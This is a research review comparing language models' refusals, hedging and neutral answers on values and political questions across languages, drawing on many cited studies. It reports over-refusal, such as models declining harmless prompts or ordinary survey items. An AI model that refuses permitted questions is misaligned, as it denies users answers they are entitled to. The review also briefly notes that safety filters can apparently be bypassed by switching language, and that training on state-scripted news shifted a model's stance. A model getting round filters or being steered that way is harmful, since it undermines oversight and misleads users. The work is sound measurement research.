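Sensitive subjects dominate the top of the table, but sensitivity does not fully explain the ranking. The models answered "how would you describe your state of health" slightly less often than the question on prostitution. The health question, like the one on national pride, concerns something a model does not have. The models also answered the economic question on who should own businesses less often than the one on prostitution. They almost always answered the question on fear of the boss, which concerns authority but does not call for a moral judgment.

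The appendix also breaks down Claude 3.5 Sonnet's replies by item and country, and the gap between languages is large. On the homosexuality item, 36% of its replies across the three persona versions were valid for India and Iran, 44% for the Arab countries and 100% for the United States. These figures understate the effect of language, because a third of the prompts for each country were in English, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave valid replies to all of those.

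Subtracting the English prompts leaves 24 replies per item in each local language. The number of valid ones was:

| Item | Hindi | Farsi | Arabic | Turkish | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Homosexuality | 1 | 1 | 4 | 9 | 15 |
| Suicide | 3 | 13 | 22 | 14 | 16 |
| Sex before marriage | 15 | 5 | 12 | 23 | 19 |
| Abortion | 17 | 17 | 18 | 21 | 16 |

In English the model answered all four items every time. In Hindi it rated homosexuality only once in 24 attempts, although it gave a rating all 12 times when asked in English to answer as an Indian. This low rate can't be seen in its overall valid reply rate in Hindi, which was 88.4% with the human persona. Valid reply rates also depended on the item. The same model gave valid replies about suicide much less often in Hindi than in Arabic, and about sex before marriage much less often in Farsi than in Turkish. All of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's invalid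 replies to persona prompts came from just 14 questions.

The counts are small, and the 24 replies come from repeating only two prompts, but the difference between 1 in 24 and 12 in 12 is large enough that a significance test is hardly needed.

### Invalid replies that are not refusals

Bulté and Rigouts Terryn deliberately report a valid reply rate instead of a refusal rate. They gave every unusable reply the same code, so readers cannot tell from their tables whether a model declined to answer or failed to understand. Their examples show how varied the unusable replies were.

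Many replies were refusals on the grounds that an AI has no beliefs or that the matter was too sensitive to answer with a number. Other models repeated the question, translated it, or promised to help and then stopped. Llama 3.1 70B produced 57 gibberish replies, some of which looked like fragments of computer code. All 57 came from the experiments for the Arab countries, China, Iran, Japan, Russia and Turkey, and Iran had the most. The model's developers had not tuned it for any of those countries' languages, but they had not tuned it for Dutch either, and Dutch prompts produced no gibberish.

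A few invalid replies expressed a clear opinion. When asked in Dutch how far homosexuality can be justified, Claude 3.5 Haiku objected that a sexual orientation is not an act to be judged and that people have the right to love whom they want. This reply contains a stronger opinion than most valid ones, but the researchers could not place it on the scale. On the suicide item, several models urged the user to seek help and sometimes gave a phone number. That looks like safety training, and it is probably what most people would want from a chatbot asked about suicide with no context.

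Without a persona, models sometimes answered as human beings and sometimes as machines, and both kinds of answer counted as valid. GPT-4, for example, rated leisure time either as very important or as not important at all, explaining in the second case that it needs no leisure. The researchers therefore used the prompts without a persona only to calculate reply rates.

Results from medicine suggest that the effect of language on these models' refusal rates depends on the subject. *HealMed* (2026) put open-ended medical questions to four models in nine languages and counted only explicit refusals that contained no useful information. GPT-4o refused 2.0% in Zulu, 1.5% in Swahili and none in English or German. GPT-5.4 refused 0.06% overall. These figures are not directly comparable with those in the values study, which covered mostly different languages and defined refusal more broadly. Still,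 GPT-4o left more than a quarter of the value items unanswered in Farsi and Russian, far above the 2.0% of medical questions it refused in Zulu.

### Neutral on average, with firm exceptions

When the models did answer, Bulté and Rigouts Terryn found that their average scores were close to the middle of the scale for 23 of the 63 items, including items on nervousness, state ownership, divorce and euthanasia. They suggest that developers deliberately tuned the models towards centrist or inoffensive replies.

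That is plausible, but an average near the middle is weak evidence for it. If five models rate something 2 and five rate it 9, the average is exactly neutral even though no model gave a neutral answer. The finding also pools languages and personas, so it does not show how often a model picked the middle option in any one language.

Neutral averages and non-answers do not always go together. Abortion drew few valid replies and a near-neutral average rating of 5.6 out of 10. Homosexuality also drew many non-answers, but the models that answered rated it 8.7 on average, compared with 4.6 among human respondents in the countries with data. The models' answers were also far from neutral on whether to put the environment or the economy first, with 98% choosing the environment.

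### Two smaller tests in which English drew more refusals

Sträter (2024) reached a different conclusion about English in *LLM Values*, a small student project done in four weeks for a course on AI alignment. Sträter asked GPT-4o, GPT-3.5, Mistral Large and Claude Opus in 20 languages to rate their agreement with controversial claims from 1 to 9, with 5 marked as neutral.

Sträter found that the models sometimes refused claims about politics, religion or personal views, mostly in English and much less often in rarer languages. Claude Opus refused most and GPT-3.5 least. Sträter also found that models refused more when a claim was more controversial in the culture associated with the prompt language. Homosexuality is more contested in many countries outside the English-speaking world, so for that subject the first finding would suggest more refusals in English and the second would suggest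 more in those countries' languages. The project summary gives no refusal rates, so we can't tell how large the English effect was.

A year later, the journalist Kelsey Piper (2025) reported something similar for newer models in *Do AIs think differently in different languages?* Piper wrote 15 questions based on the World Values Survey, paid people to translate them, and asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp each question three times in each of six languages. The models typically declined to agree or disagree about abortion or the existence of God in every language. On many borderline questions, they refused one or two times out of three in English but generally never in Hindi, Arabic or Chinese.

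French behaved like English, and Spanish did so less often. Piper points out that the amount of training text cannot explain this, since Chinese has plenty. The test is too small to support many further conclusions. With three attempts per question, a model that refuses 30% of the time in every language will, by chance, refuse at least once in about two-thirds of cases and not at all in the rest. A pattern across many questions is better evidence than the result on any single question, but the test has only 15.

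### Newer models

An informal 2026 test asked OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 to score a set of topics from 0 to 100 for how important and positive they are for society. The test used four languages, including Arabic, Hindi and Chinese, with 20 samples per language. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused all 20 samples in Hindi, and no other combination of model and language had a similar refusal rate. In the other languages, Sonnet gave nearly everything a score between about 60 and 70.

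In the other results, the answers themselves differed between languages. In Arabic, the models generally gave lower scores to homosexuality, sex before marriage and abortion, and higher scores to religion, Islam and Christianity. Their scores for gender equality, democracy and free speech changed much less. In Chinese, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored homosexuality relatively high. The two larger models varied more between languages than the two smaller ones, but the difference was not statistically significant.

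The Hindi result is easy to overinterpret. Each request apparently covered the whole list of topics, so one objectionable topic or one unfortunate phrase in the translation could have caused the model to refuse the whole list. The 20 samples all used the same prompt, so they show that the refusal was stable but are not independent evidence about Hindi. The test also used few topics and reduced each judgement to a single number.

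The Hindi refusals and those of Claude 3.5 Sonnet are not enough to establish a steady trait in the model family. Piper tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came between the two models, and generally found no refusals in Hindi on the borderline questions. The prompts in the three tests differed too much to show whether the models had changed.

Even in a single language, refusal rates can change greatly from one version of a model to the next. In the English-only survey by Wightman and colleagues, the rate rose from 8.5% for Claude Opus 4.6 to 20.8% for Claude Opus 4.7, and fell from 12.2% for GPT-5.2 to 4.6% for GPT-5.5. These changes are larger than most of the average differences between languages in the 11-language study, so a language ranking based on GPT-4 is weak evidence about a model on sale today.

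A model that answers a values questionnaire freely may still refuse other political prompts. Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3 answered almost every question in Bulté and Rigouts Terryn's study. *Model Audit* compares answers to political prompts in Chinese with those in another language. In that comparison, Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 23.8% of the prompts in one or both languages, and DeepSeek V4 Pro refused 22.5%. When they refused prompts about leaders outside China, the models often cited a policy of non-interference. The two studies used different model versions and different questions, so the higher refusal rates are not evidence that the two model families have become more cautious about values in general.

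### Why the studies disagree about English

Sträter and Piper found more refusals in English than in most other languages, but in the 11-language study, English had nearly the highest valid reply rate. These results conflict less than they seem to, partly because the studies counted different things.

GPT-3.5 is the clearest example of how refusal counts and valid reply rates can differ. It refused least of the four models in Sträter's project but had the lowest valid reply rate of the ten in the larger study. Sträter noted that GPT-3.5's rating often could not be retrieved or contradicted its explanation. Both results can be true because a count of refusals leaves out such failures, while a count of invalid replies includes every reply without a usable rating. If models misread prompts more often outside English, counting invalid replies will make English look better even when refusals are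 equally common in every language.

The persona prompts explain some of the remaining conflict. English ranked high in the 11-language study because the human persona helped more in English than in any other language. Without a persona, which is closer to how people normally use a chatbot, English ranked sixth and was almost exactly average.

Whether English draws more or fewer non-answers than other languages can depend on which model is tested. With no persona, GPT-4 gave more valid replies in English (63.5%) than in any other language, while GPT-3.5 gave fewer in English (73.3%) than in Arabic (90.6%) or Hindi (100%). Service filters can also block a question in only some languages, as happened when Nguyen and colleagues asked about genetic modification and the question was blocked in Norwegian but not in English.

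The studies also used different questions. Sträter chose controversial claims, while the larger study mixed questions about abortion with milder ones about leisure time and pleasant colleagues, which raise the valid reply rate in every language. That difference alone does not explain the conflict, because English's advantage over Hindi and Farsi grows for Claude 3.5 Sonnet when only the most sensitive items are counted.

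Small changes in a question's wording may affect refusals more than its subject does. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) tested each item in 30 prompt variants and found that a model could give the same answer whenever it answered, yet refuse a large share of the variants. AceGPT-7B, a model built for Arabic, refused inconsistently when asked about the importance of God in the survey's original wording. A paraphrase chosen partly to avoid refusals had hidden this problem. Libovický's rewording of personal items may have hidden refusals in the same way.

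On present evidence, English does not consistently draw more or fewer refusals than other languages. The larger study deserves more weight on the models it tested, because it has far more data and publishes its rates. But its best-supported finding about language is only that particular models often fail to answer questions in one language that they readily answer in another, such as GPT-4 in Farsi or Claude 3.5 Sonnet on homosexuality in Hindi.

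## Refusal by language on contested political and moral statements

Many survey items ask about general attitudes, such as how important God is in one's life. Parties, governments and campaign groups make more specific claims, often about a particular law or group of people, and a model that answers a general question may still decline to judge a specific claim. *CIVICS* (Pistilli, Leidinger and colleagues, 2024) contains 699 such statements in German, French, Italian, Turkish and English. Native or near-native speakers on the research team chose them from the publications of governments, parties, rights groups and news agencies in eight countries.

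CIVICS put each statement to five chat models that anyone can download: Qwen 1.5 32B, Command-R, Mistral 7B, Gemma 1.1 7B and Llama 3 8B. The prompt asked whether the statement was true and told the model to answer first and then explain. If a statement was not in English, the models also received an English translation, with the whole prompt in English. Each model therefore judged these statements in two languages, which makes CIVICS a fairly direct test of the effect of language.

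In one statement, the Italian advocacy group Arcigay accuses the political majority behind Giorgia Meloni of making LGBTQI people the target of propaganda. Llama called it true, Command-R called it false, and Gemma declined to give political opinions.

### Refusals by topic

Pistilli and colleagues counted 351 refusals in 6,290 replies (5.6%) from five models, which each received 699 original statements and 559 translations. The last column of the table shows each topic's refusals divided by its number of replies, which follows from the number of statements in each language.

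| Topic | Statements | Refusals | Share of replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| LGBTQI rights | 194 | 110 | 5.9% |
| Social welfare | 218 | 99 | 5.2% |
| Immigration | 126 | 75 | 6.1% |
| Disability rights | 128 | 64 | 5.8% |
| Surrogacy | 33 | 3 | 1.5% |

(The paper's own table lists 244 German statements on disability rights, but its totals only add up if the number is 24. Its total for social welfare is also one too high.)

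Pistilli and colleagues conclude from the raw counts that LGBTQI rights and immigration are the more sensitive topics. But the shares of replies that were refusals give little basis for ranking the topics, since four of the five are within one percentage point of each other. LGBTQI rights has the most refusals mainly because it has many statements, most of which the models saw twice. Disability rights drew refusals about as often, though few people would call it a taboo subject. Surrogacy has a lower share, but that figure is based on only 195 replies, and at least some of its statements describe the law on who counts as a child's parent rather than take a side.

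### Did English draw more refusals?

The abstract of *CIVICS* states that models refused consistently more often when the statement was in English or translated. The published counts by country do point that way:

| Source of the statements | Refusals in the original language | Refusals in English translation |
|---|---|---|
| Germany (183) | 29 (3.2%) | 77 (8.4%) |
| Italy (115) | 23 (4.0%) | 52 (9.0%) |
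| Turkey (101) | Not given | 73 (14.5%) |
| France (128) | Not given | 38 (5.9%) |

Translating German and Italian statements more than doubled the refusals. The effect was probably larger for Turkish statements, since the paper's ranking implies that the Turkish originals drew no more refusals than the Italian ones.

But Qwen produced 257 of the 351 refusals, refusing in about a fifth of its replies. Mistral refused 48 times, Llama 21, Gemma 17 and Command-R 8. The four groups of translations in the table drew 240 refusals. Since the other models together refused only 94 times in the whole experiment, at least 146 of those 240 came from Qwen. The other four models may also have refused more in English, but these totals don't show whether they did.

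Nor were all the refusals about sensitive subjects. The researchers searched the English refusals for common five-word phrases, and Qwen's most frequent one was "have access to real-time information", which appeared 32 times. Mistral and Gemma gave similar reasons. A model that takes "is the following statement true" as a request for a fact check may decline because it cannot look anything up. Llama was different. Its most common phrase was "a response that perpetuates harmful", which appeared 17 times in a model with only 21 refusals, and that does look like safety training. (Qwen's phrase covers at most 32 of its 257 refusals, so it leaves most of them unexplained.)

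Translation may make a fact check harder. A Turkish sentence about "our laws" is very likely about Turkey, but the same sentence in English could be about any country. If this matters, translations should draw more refusals than statements originally written in English. The paper gives no overall refusal count for the English originals. Subtracting the groups it does list leaves 59 refusals, which the English originals share with the French and Turkish originals and all the statements from French-speaking Canada. Even if all 59 came from the English originals, their refusal rate would be 8.4%, and it is probably well below that. The translations in the table average 9.1%. The comparison is rough because the two groups cover different mixes of topics, but it suggests that translated statements were more prone to refusal than the English originals.

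The labels may also be unreliable. Command-R classified all the replies, including its own, and its developers had not fine-tuned it for Turkish. If it missed refusals written in Turkish, the gap between the Turkish originals and their translations would look wider than it was.

CIVICS is reasonable evidence that Qwen 1.5 refused political statements more often in English translation than in the original language, but weak evidence about English in general. The finding is also already dated, since the later Qwen model in Bulté and Rigouts Terryn's study gave a valid answer to every survey item in all 11 languages.

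### Neutral ratings without safety training

Pistilli and colleagues also tested seven base models, which have been trained to continue text but not yet to act as assistants. They compared the probabilities of "Yes" and "No", or the equivalent words in the other languages, rather than reading written replies. Each statement came with six questions. Three were positive, such as whether the statement was true, and three were negative, such as whether it was false. If "Yes" was more probable for most of the positive questions and "No" for most of the negative ones, the researchers recorded "agree". The reverse pattern counted as "disagree", and everything else as "neutral".

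Across models and languages, "neutral" was the most common rating, followed by "agree". The same was true in a second experiment, whose questions named the topic and asked about the values in the statement.

These neutral ratings have little in common with neutral answers in a survey, because the models had no middle option to choose. A model that favours "Yes" regardless of the question is neutral under this rule, since it accepts both the statement and its opposite. In three versions of the model Yi, with 6, 9 and 34 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), the larger versions both agreed and disagreed more often, leaving fewer neutral ratings. Better understanding of the questions explains this pattern more easily than caution about politics does.

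Base models have had no safety training, so it cannot explain their neutral ratings. The chat version of Llama 3 8B had fewer neutral ratings than the base version. But the researchers scored the chat version from its written replies and the base version from probabilities, so the drop could come from the method as easily as from the training.

The ratings also differed by language, with "disagree" most common for Italian prompts and "agree" for English ones. But the Italian and English statements were about different topics, so this difference is not purely an effect of language either.

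### Swiss votes in four languages

For each national vote, the Swiss government publishes a booklet in German, French, Italian and Romansh, which gives researchers official versions of the same political text in four languages. In *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, Barmettler (2026) asked nine models to answer only yes or no on 48 votes held between March 2021 and March 2026. The models received a short summary, the summary with factual background, or the full text with the arguments for and against.

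Barmettler first gave a different test to 72 models. This was Smartvote, a questionnaire that matches Swiss voters with candidates, with items such as whether the country should introduce a minimum wage of 4,000 francs a month. It has four answers and no neutral option. Barmettler excluded four models because they left more than a quarter of the items unanswered:

- Gemini 3.1 Pro (83.6%)
- QVQ-72B (53.7%)
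- o1-preview (32.8%)
- Gemini 3 Flash (25.4%)

Two more entries were dropped, one because it was a duplicate and the other because it answered only 8 of the 75 questions. The remaining 66 each answered at least three-quarters of them, which shows how much models from the same period can differ on the same questions. All the questions were in German, so the Smartvote data can't be used to compare languages.

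The votes allow a comparison by language. Six of the nine models rarely or never failed to answer. The other three behaved very differently from each other:

| Model | German, summary only | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98% unanswered | 54% in Romansh; 13% with the full text |
| Grok 4.20 | 0% | 22–27% in German and 50–73% in French with the two longer texts |
| Mistral Large | 0% | 42% in Romansh with the summary only |

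With more text in the prompt, Gemini answered far more often and Grok less often. Gemini answered more often in Romansh than in German, and Mistral did the reverse. No general rule about language or context fits all three models.

Gemini's result seems to reflect a cautious policy on political questions, because its German is excellent and it answered most of the vote questions once it had the full text. Yet it left more than four-fifths of the Smartvote prompts unanswered, even though they included arguments for and against. Perhaps a long official document makes the task look like reading comprehension, while a question about what Switzerland should do still looks like a request for an opinion.

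For Grok and Mistral, it is less clear that these were refusals. Barmettler searched each reply for the words for yes and no in the relevant language, and counted any reply that was ambiguous or ran to several paragraphs as a refusal. A longer text could have prompted Grok to write a longer answer, and a reasoned "no" in three paragraphs would then count as declining to vote. Mistral may have struggled with Romansh, which has about 60,000 regular speakers. *IndicSafe* (2026), a safety test for South Asian languages, reports that a smaller Mistral model, Mistral 7B, refused 61.6% of harmless prompts in Punjabi, which is also scarce in training data. The subject of the prompts is unlikely to be the main reason for so many refusals of harmless requests.

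(The French, Italian and Romansh prompts also kept the title of the vote in German. This is a small flaw, but it means that none of them was entirely in one language.)

Barmettler concludes that speakers of minority languages may have different access to answers, as well as receive different answers. The data support a difference in access better than they support the idea that minority-language speakers are at a disadvantage. A Romansh speaker who asked Mistral would have received fewer answers than a German speaker. With Gemini and the short summary, the German speaker would have received fewer, although German is Switzerland's largest language.

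Barmettler also takes the results as evidence that users can get round safety filters by adding context or switching language. That is plausible for Gemini, but for the other two it assumes that a filter was the cause.

A model can answer nearly every question and still give different answers in different languages. Llama 4 Maverick rarely failed to answer, but it voted yes on 54% of the proposals in French and 94% in Italian. GPT-5.4, by contrast, gave the same answer in all four languages on 47 of the 48 votes. Mistral had missing answers as well as inconsistent ones, with a yes rate of 17% in German and 82% in Romansh. The Romansh figure covers only about 28 votes because the rest had no usable answer.

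### Questions about governments and leaders

ABC News' *AI chatbots at risk of spreading govt restrictions on online speech* (2026) reports that researchers asked ChatGPT whether China is a democracy. It replied in English that China is not generally considered one, and in Chinese that this depends on how you define "democracy". This is the best-known recent example of answers to a question about political authority differing by language, and ChatGPT did not refuse in either language.

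In the Chinese reply, at least as quoted, ChatGPT hedged. It engaged with the question without objecting to the subject, but it did not commit to an answer. On a survey form, the English reply would have a score and the Chinese one would not, unless a coder treated "it depends" as the middle of the scale. A count of refusals would be zero in both languages and miss this difference. Hedging can be a fair response to a disputed word, but "democracy" is no less disputed in English.

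In *State media control influences large language models* (*Nature*, 2026), Waight, Yang and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 open-ended questions in Chinese and English about political leaders, institutions and systems. They translated each pair of replies into a single language so that the nine research assistants comparing them could not tell which had originally been in Chinese. For questions about China, the assistants judged the reply to the Chinese prompt more favourable to China 75.3% of the time. For other questions the figure was 52.8%, close to chance.

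The researchers repeated the test with more models and with another model as the judge. The Chinese replies were more favourable in 68.8% of comparisons for Claude Sonnet, 72.6% for GPT-3.5, 84.0% for GPT-4o and 88.2% for Claude Opus.

These percentages don't measure how often models hedge, because a reply can be more favourable by avoiding a criticism, adding praise or firmly taking the opposite side. Llama 2 took the opposite side after the researchers trained it further on news scripted by the Chinese state. Asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy, the model originally answered yes, but after the training it answered no and described China as a democratic country. A researcher who looks only for refusals and neutral answers would miss this change of position.

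Refusals played a small part in the project, and the researchers removed any that occurred. When they repeated the comparison with real users' questions, they dropped 37 observations because the model had refused to answer. The results therefore describe the direction of the remaining answers.

Reluctance to answer may also have hidden some of the slant. In a further test, Waight and colleagues compared models' replies in English with their replies in the main languages of 37 countries. In countries with less press freedom, replies in the local language were generally more favourable to those in power. This pattern was much weaker for questions about individual leaders, especially with the Claude models, whose replies were about equally favourable in both languages. The researchers attribute this to Claude's general reluctance to judge political figures. If a model is evasive in both languages,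 comparing its replies will not reveal a slant it might show if pressed.

The models in the *Nature* paper are no longer current. *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, an article on the political science site Good Authority, reports that the researchers repeated the analyses with newer models, including GPT-5.5, and found the same pattern. Solomon Messing, one of the team, writes on the blog solomonmg that every current model they tested was still more favourable to China's leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English. DeepSeek V4 Pro was overwhelmingly favourable in both languages, so its position on this subject differed little between them.

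Barmettler cites an older study by Aleksandra Urman and Mykola Makhortykh in which Google's Bard, the predecessor of Gemini, refused to answer 90% of questions about Vladimir Putin in Russian and 19% in English. This 71-point gap is one of the largest on record, but it concerns a single leader and a chatbot that has since been renamed.

Refusals can depend on the country a question is about as well as on its language. ABC News also describes a study by the Oversight Board, a quasi-independent body connected with Meta, which put seven kinds of political request to ten models, all in English. Claude agreed to make a pamphlet critical of Donald Trump or King Charles III, but declined to make one critical of the king of Thailand, the crown prince of Saudi Arabia or the leader of China. Across the models, refusals were more common when requests concerned governments that restrict criticism. Someone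 who tested criticism of the Thai king only in Thai, and of King Charles only in English, could easily mistake this difference for an effect of language.

### Sexuality, politics, authority and religion compared

Few studies cover all four subjects with the same models and method. Bulté and Rigouts Terryn's survey comes closest. The models it tested gave more valid replies in English than in the local languages on homosexuality and state ownership of business. The gap was widest for the importance of religion and close to zero for fear of the boss. The persona changed along with the language, so these comparisons are only weak evidence of where language matters.

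The same study's result on sexuality is much clearer. Claude 3.5 Sonnet almost never rated homosexuality when prompted in Hindi, though it always did in English. CIVICS adds little to this. It charts refusals on LGBTQI rights by language, but its original statements differ between languages, and Qwen produced most of the refusals in CIVICS overall.

Political questions have the most evidence, and the best of it comes from the Swiss votes because every language version of the text is official. On authority, models seem to have little difficulty answering survey items about obedience and bosses in any language, but questions about particular rulers and governments can produce large differences between languages, which may be refusals, hedges or more flattering answers.

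Religion has the least evidence, because research on refusals and religion mostly varies the group that the prompt mentions and keeps the language fixed. *Divine LLaMAs* (2024) asked models to attribute emotions to people of different faiths. Llama 3 8B refused 7.7% of the prompts about Jews and 7.4% of those about Muslims, the highest rates for any group, while Mistral and GPT-4o did not show this excess caution. *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) used harmful requests and also found the most refusals for Jews and Muslims, and the fewest for Taoists. Neither result shows whether a model refuses more often when the prompt is in Arabic rather than English.

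*Sacred or Synthetic?* (2025) compared how models answered questions of Islamic law in Arabic and English. It reports that, under a prompt that pressed models to abstain when appropriate, Gemini abstained on 90% of the Arabic questions and 20% of the English ones. Fanar, a model built for Arabic, abstained on 84% in Arabic and 25% in English.

However, these questions test knowledge of what a school of Islamic law teaches, not agreement with it. The models were also less accurate in Arabic. Without the option to abstain, GPT-4o's share of fully correct answers was 46% in English and 28% in Arabic, although the questions were originally in Arabic. A model should abstain more often in a language in which it is wrong more often, so the gap may reflect appropriate caution about accuracy more than avoidance of religion. Gemini gave a wrong answer 40% of the time in English, so its English replies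 are a poor standard for judging how often it should abstain in Arabic.

The table sets out the clearest gap for each subject.

| Subject | Clearest gap between languages | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Sexuality | Claude 3.5 Sonnet rated homosexuality in 1 of 24 attempts in Hindi, and every time in English | One older model |
| Politics | Gemini 3.1 Pro left 98% of votes unanswered in German and 54% in Romansh | Disappears largely with longer texts |
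| Authority | Bard refused 90% of questions about Putin in Russian and 19% in English | One leader, obsolete chatbot |
| Religion | Gemini abstained on 90% of questions on Islamic law in Arabic and 20% in English | Knowledge, not opinion |

Evidence on religious opinions is limited. Piper found that models typically declined to take a position on the existence of God in every language tested, including Arabic and Hindi, which suggests that this behavior is consistent across languages. The informal 2026 test found higher scores for religion in Arabic, which is a difference in the content of the answers. The main results of Bulté and Rigouts Terryn's survey pool the Turkish responses to the religion item with those in other languages, and there appears to be no published refusal rate on religious items for Indonesian. The omission is odd because the World Values Survey already includes questions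 about God and religious practice in both languages, so researchers would not need to translate them.

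## How often models choose the middle option in each language

A neutral answer is a valid reply, so refusal counts and valid reply rates do not show how often a model picks the middle of the scale. Researchers rarely publish the share of middle answers for each language. They usually publish the average score, which can be near the middle for several unrelated reasons.

### How a score ends up in the middle

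A model may choose the middle option because it has learned a habit of balance. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, asked GPT-4o to compare the value of human lives in pairs of countries. On a five-point scale, it chose the midpoint, "No preference", in every comparison. On a four-point scale without a midpoint, it ranked some countries' lives above others. Valuing lives equally is a firm moral position, and the middle option is the only way to express it, so it would be odd to call the midpoint answers evasive. The same choice is much less informative for a statement such as "It is a duty to society to have children".

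Models differ greatly in how readily they use a neutral option. *Mind the Gap* (2026) gave 24 models the extra options "equal preference" and "depends". When asked directly for their preferences, the models chose one of these between 48.2% and 100% of the time. But in tests of social bias, *To Compare, or Not to Compare* (2026) found that adding a neutral option rarely shifted the measured preference by more than five percentage points.

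Models' tendency to choose the middle option may also have little to do with values. *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* (2026) notes that several studies found models avoid the ends of the scale when they grade summaries or dialogue. Claude Sonnet 4.6's near-uniform scores for social topics could be an example of the same tendency.

A model can also be undecided, choosing "agree strongly" in one run and "disagree strongly" in the next. Its average is then in the middle even if it never picks the middle option. Here are three invented sets of ten replies on a scale from 1 to 5:

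| Ten replies | Mean | Share of real middle answers |
|---|---|---|
| Ten 3s | 3.0 | 100% |
| Five 1s and five 5s | 3.0 | 0% |
| Two 1s, two 5s and six refusals that a coder scores as 3 | 3.0 | 0% |

Averaging over different questions has a similar effect. In Barmettler's test on Swiss votes, GPT-5.4 voted yes on 46% to 48% of the proposals in every language, which is close to half, even though the format allowed only yes or no.

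Some models favour a particular position in a list of options, regardless of which option is there. On a five-point scale, the middle option is normally third, and it stays third if the researcher reverses the scale. A model that always picks the third option would therefore look neutral in both orders, and only shuffling the options would reveal the bias.

Newer models still favour options in certain positions, though mostly only slightly. In *Same Judgment, Different Yes*, Huang, Lu and Cai (2026) asked eight models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6.1 sol, to judge up to 105 short moral stories in six languages. Given two labelled statements, the models chose the second one about 55% of the time on average. The figure was 62% for Mistral Medium 3.5 and 51% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite.

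The models also leaned towards "no" in every language. A model that answers "no" to both "Was it wrong?" and "Was it right?" gets an average score exactly halfway between the two judgements. The strength of this tendency depended on the combination of model and language, so it could move scores towards the middle more in one language than in another.

Finally, the coder can produce the middle score. *Mimicry without understanding* (2026), a study of decision bias, assigned 0.5 to the 3.5% of cases in which GPT-4o chose neither of two options. CIVICS recorded contradictory yes and no answers as neutral. A coder can also misread a clear answer. After questions such as "Wasn't it wrong?", Huang and colleagues checked whether the models used "yes" to mean "it was wrong", as English speakers usually do. On average, the opening word followed this convention in 97% of English replies, 58% of German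 ones and 21% of Chinese ones. A coder who read only the first word and applied the English rule would reverse almost half the German replies, and firm judgements could then average out near the midpoint.

Researchers disagree about whether to code a balanced text as the middle of the scale. *Do Political Opinions Transfer Between Western Languages?* (2025) codes balanced texts as neutral and gives refusals a separate code. *Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?* (2025) does not convert open-ended text into a middle category, because people use that category both when they moderately agree and when they are undecided. It also cites research suggesting that a middle option improves survey items on which many people really are neutral but makes items on polarising subjects less valid.

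### Eight languages and 5,760 prompts per item

Telling these explanations apart requires the full distribution of answers in each language, with the options shuffled. Labat and colleagues come closest to this. Their items come from the European Values Study, a survey much like the World Values Survey, in human translations for Czech, English, French, German, Norwegian, Portuguese, Russian and Spanish. After repairing mismatched translations, they had 142 items and used all 24 that had a five-point scale.

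Fifteen of these are statements with "neither agree nor disagree" in the middle. The other nine ask how concerned the respondent is about the living conditions of groups such as immigrants or the elderly. Their middle option, "to a certain extent", expresses mild concern, so the counts of neutral answers below exclude them.

For each item, the researchers used all 120 possible orders of the five options, labelled the options with either letters or numbers, and ended the prompt with nothing, a space or a new line. These combinations gave 720 prompts per item in each language, or 5,760 across the eight languages. The researchers counted the model's most probable label as its answer.

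The study first tested ten of the items on 32 models and kept the models that gave their most common answer more than 40% of the time on average, twice the rate expected by chance. Only seven passed: four Qwen 2.5 models, two Llama 3.1 models and Mistral Nemo. All seven had been trained to follow instructions. Llama 3.1 70B reached 63% with this training and 28% without it.

The researchers read only the option labels, so no model could refuse. This could push a model towards "neither agree nor disagree", the option closest to refusing, but the study had no written replies to check this against.

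### Measuring how much the language matters

Labat and colleagues used a quantity called mutual information to measure how much the language of a question helps to predict the answer. It builds on entropy, a measure of uncertainty. For a model's answers R to one item, the entropy is

H(R) = −Σ p(r) log₂ p(r)

where p(r) is the share of prompts that received answer r. The researchers merged "agree strongly" with "agree" and did the same for disagreement, which left three possible answers. A model that always gives the same answer has an entropy of 0 bits. An even split between two answers gives 1 bit, and an even split among all three gives about 1.58 bits.

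The mutual information between the answer and the language L is

I(R;L) = H(R) − H(R|L)

where H(R|L) is the average uncertainty that remains within each language. Suppose a model agrees with half the prompts and disagrees with the other half. If it always agrees in French and always disagrees in Czech, the language tells you the answer, and the mutual information is 1 bit. If it is evenly split within each language, knowing the language is no help, and the mutual information is 0. In the first case the model behaves like a multitude of monolingual models. In the second it is simply undecided. Its overall average could be at the midpoint in both.

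The table shows nine of the 15 agreement items, including those with the highest and lowest mutual information. The first two columns of figures are averages over the seven models. The last three, summed from the study's counts, show how often each answer was the most common across the 56 combinations of seven models and eight languages.

| Statement | Mutual information (bits) | Entropy (bits) | Agree | Neutral | Disagree |
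|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| You need a job to develop your talents fully | 0.56 | 1.31 | 31 | 16 | 9 |
| Caring for an ill parent is mainly the adult child's duty | 0.43 | 1.24 | 34 | 12 | 10 |
| Work should always come before spare time | 0.39 | 1.34 | 12 | 12 | 32 |
| Having children is a duty to society | 0.38 | 1.36 | 8 | 18 | 30 |
| People who don't work turn lazy | 0.23 | 1.16 | 5 | 20 | 31 |
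| Many claims about environmental threats are exaggerated | 0.20 | 1.34 | 12 | 17 | 27 |
| Homosexual couples are as good parents as others | 0.15 | 0.54 | 55 | 1 | 0 |
| I would give part of my income to prevent pollution | 0.14 | 0.46 | 55 | 1 | 0 |
| Men have more right to a job when jobs are scarce | 0.12 | 0.32 | 0 | 0 | 56 |

The mutual information is easy to misread without the entropy. On men's right to a job, language accounts for only 0.12 bits because the models' answers hardly varied. That is still more than a third of the 0.32 bits of entropy, about the same proportion as for the care of ill parents. On exaggerated environmental claims, the answers varied a great deal, but language accounts for only 0.20 of 1.34 bits, so most of the variation was within each language.

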